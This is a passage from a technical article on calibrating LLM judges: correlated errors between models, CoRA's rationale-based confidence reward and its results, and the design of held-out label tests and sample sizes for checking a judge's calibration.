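$$0.95\times 0.8+0.05\times 0.2=0.77$$

that its answer is good. If it reports 95 percent instead, it is overconfident by 18 points, however well it predicts GPT-5.4.

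Checking against a third model doesn't remove this problem, because models share errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 difficult items from tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Errors correlated at 0.60 between a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, but at 0.41 between human groups and either model. Claude was wrong and the human majority was right on 12.7 percent of items.

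Predicting another model's scores is still useful for reducing calls to that model, for instance by sending it only the answers it might reject. To estimate how likely an answer is to be good, a team also needs human labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their results with human preferences, and they trained each version only once.

### Matching confidence to the rationale

Another approach is to make a model's confidence depend on the quality of its reasons. In *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers multiple-choice questions after writing a rationale. Its confidence $C$ is the probability it gives its chosen option at the end. A judge then rates how well the rationale supports that option, from 0 to 1, without seeing the correct answer. With this rating as $Q$, the reward is

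$$R=A(1+\lambda T)-\gamma(1-A)\,C-\beta\max(C-Q,0)$$

$A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $T$ is higher when confidence and support are both high and close together, and the Greek letters are constants. The second term penalizes confidence in wrong answers, and the third penalizes confidence that exceeds the support. The method therefore still uses outside labels, although the judge doesn't see them.

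These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on 500 medical exam questions. The last two columns use ratings from a different judge than the one used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average support | Average gap between confidence and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 0.469 | 0.815 | 0.183 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 54.6% | 0.433 | 0.826 | 0.169 |
| CoRA | 55.6% | 0.422 | 0.945 | 0.060 |

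CoRA cut the gap between confidence and support by two thirds but hardly improved ECE. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equaled its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99 percent before any training and 98 percent after CoRA training. The gap narrowed because the judge rated the rationales higher, while the model remained almost certain of answers that were wrong 44 percent of the time.

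The remaining errors are wrong answers with convincing rationales. Once $Q$ is close to 1, the third term is zero for both wrong and right answers, and only the second term, which depends on the correct answers, still discourages confidence. If the judge makes the same factual error about a drug as the model, it will rate a rationale based on that error as well supported.

A judge's rating is more useful when the judge can check the steps. CoRA gave all three models tested a lower ECE than rewarding correct answers alone on mathematics questions, but did so only for Gemma on the medical questions. The same limit would apply to a judge that compares two responses, because a second model that also favors tidy headings will rate "A is better organized" as a good reason to choose A.

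### A test for judges trained on their own rationales

Developers who train a judge on its own rationales can test it after every round on held-out human labels to see whether its calibration is getting worse. They can reuse the same labels each round because the labels depend on the items and not on the judge's outputs. If they also use these labels to decide when to stop training, as in RecurSE, they need a second set for the final result, and a third if they fit a map to correct the judge's confidence.

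The people who supply the labels should not see the judge's rationales. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Claude with short rationales, the raters' accuracy barely changed overall but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the items where Claude was wrong. Raters weren't randomly assigned to work with or without this help, so other differences may have contributed. They also weren't experts, and without help their majority answer was right on only 62.5 percent of all items. Difficult items need labels from specialists or from a direct check, such as running the code.

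After each round, the team should report score agreement, ECE and the Brier score separately. It should also measure confidence the same way every time, because a switch from stated confidence to token probability could look like an effect of training.

The results also need to be split by type of item. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of arithmetic items and style comparisons, always states 80 percent confidence, and is right on 95 percent of the arithmetic items and 65 percent of the style comparisons. Its overall ECE is zero, but its confidence is off by 15 points on both types. When Shi and colleagues rescaled models' confidence, ECE fell for the combined data but stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual data sets. It is best to choose the types before training and to include some where a likely bias gives the wrong verdict, such as pairs in which the worse response is longer.

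For judgments of correct or incorrect, accuracy should also be split into how often the judge accepts good responses and how often it rejects bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both rates using items labelled by both people and the judge. The separate rates show when a judge is growing more lenient, which was hard to see from overall agreement in DRACO.

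Finally, the team should train a control judge on the same items and labels, with the same method, but on verdicts without rationales. Comparing the two judges would separate the effect of the rationales from that of the labels and the extra training.

The number of labels depends on the smallest gap that matters. Suppose a judge states 80 percent on average and is right 75 percent of the time. With $n$ labelled items, the standard error of its measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25/n}$. To detect the gap in 80 percent of such tests, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide, so

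$$n=\left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2\times 0.75\times 0.25=588$$

With 100 labels, the same test can reliably detect only gaps of 12 points or more, and with 16 labels, only gaps of 30 or more. Sixteen labels may therefore be enough to fit a useful temperature but not to check that it worked. Testing five types of item separately takes about 2,900 labels. Afrin and Shihab's figure is higher, at 1,266 labels per domain for a margin of 5 points, because their bound makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed and covers several maps at once.

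Comparing the judge with its control takes more labels, since both measured gaps contain noise. Detecting a 5-point difference between their gaps would take 1,176 items if the two judges' errors were uncorrelated. The requirement drops back to 588 if both judge the same items and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

These numbers are for the gap between average confidence and accuracy, in which overconfidence on some items can cancel underconfidence on others. ECE avoids most of that cancelling, but chance inflates it in small samples. A perfectly calibrated judge that is right about 80 percent of the time in each of ten equal groups will have a measured ECE of about 0.10 on average with 100 items, and about 0.04 with 588. The Brier score has no such inflation, so it is safer for comparing rounds when labels are few.
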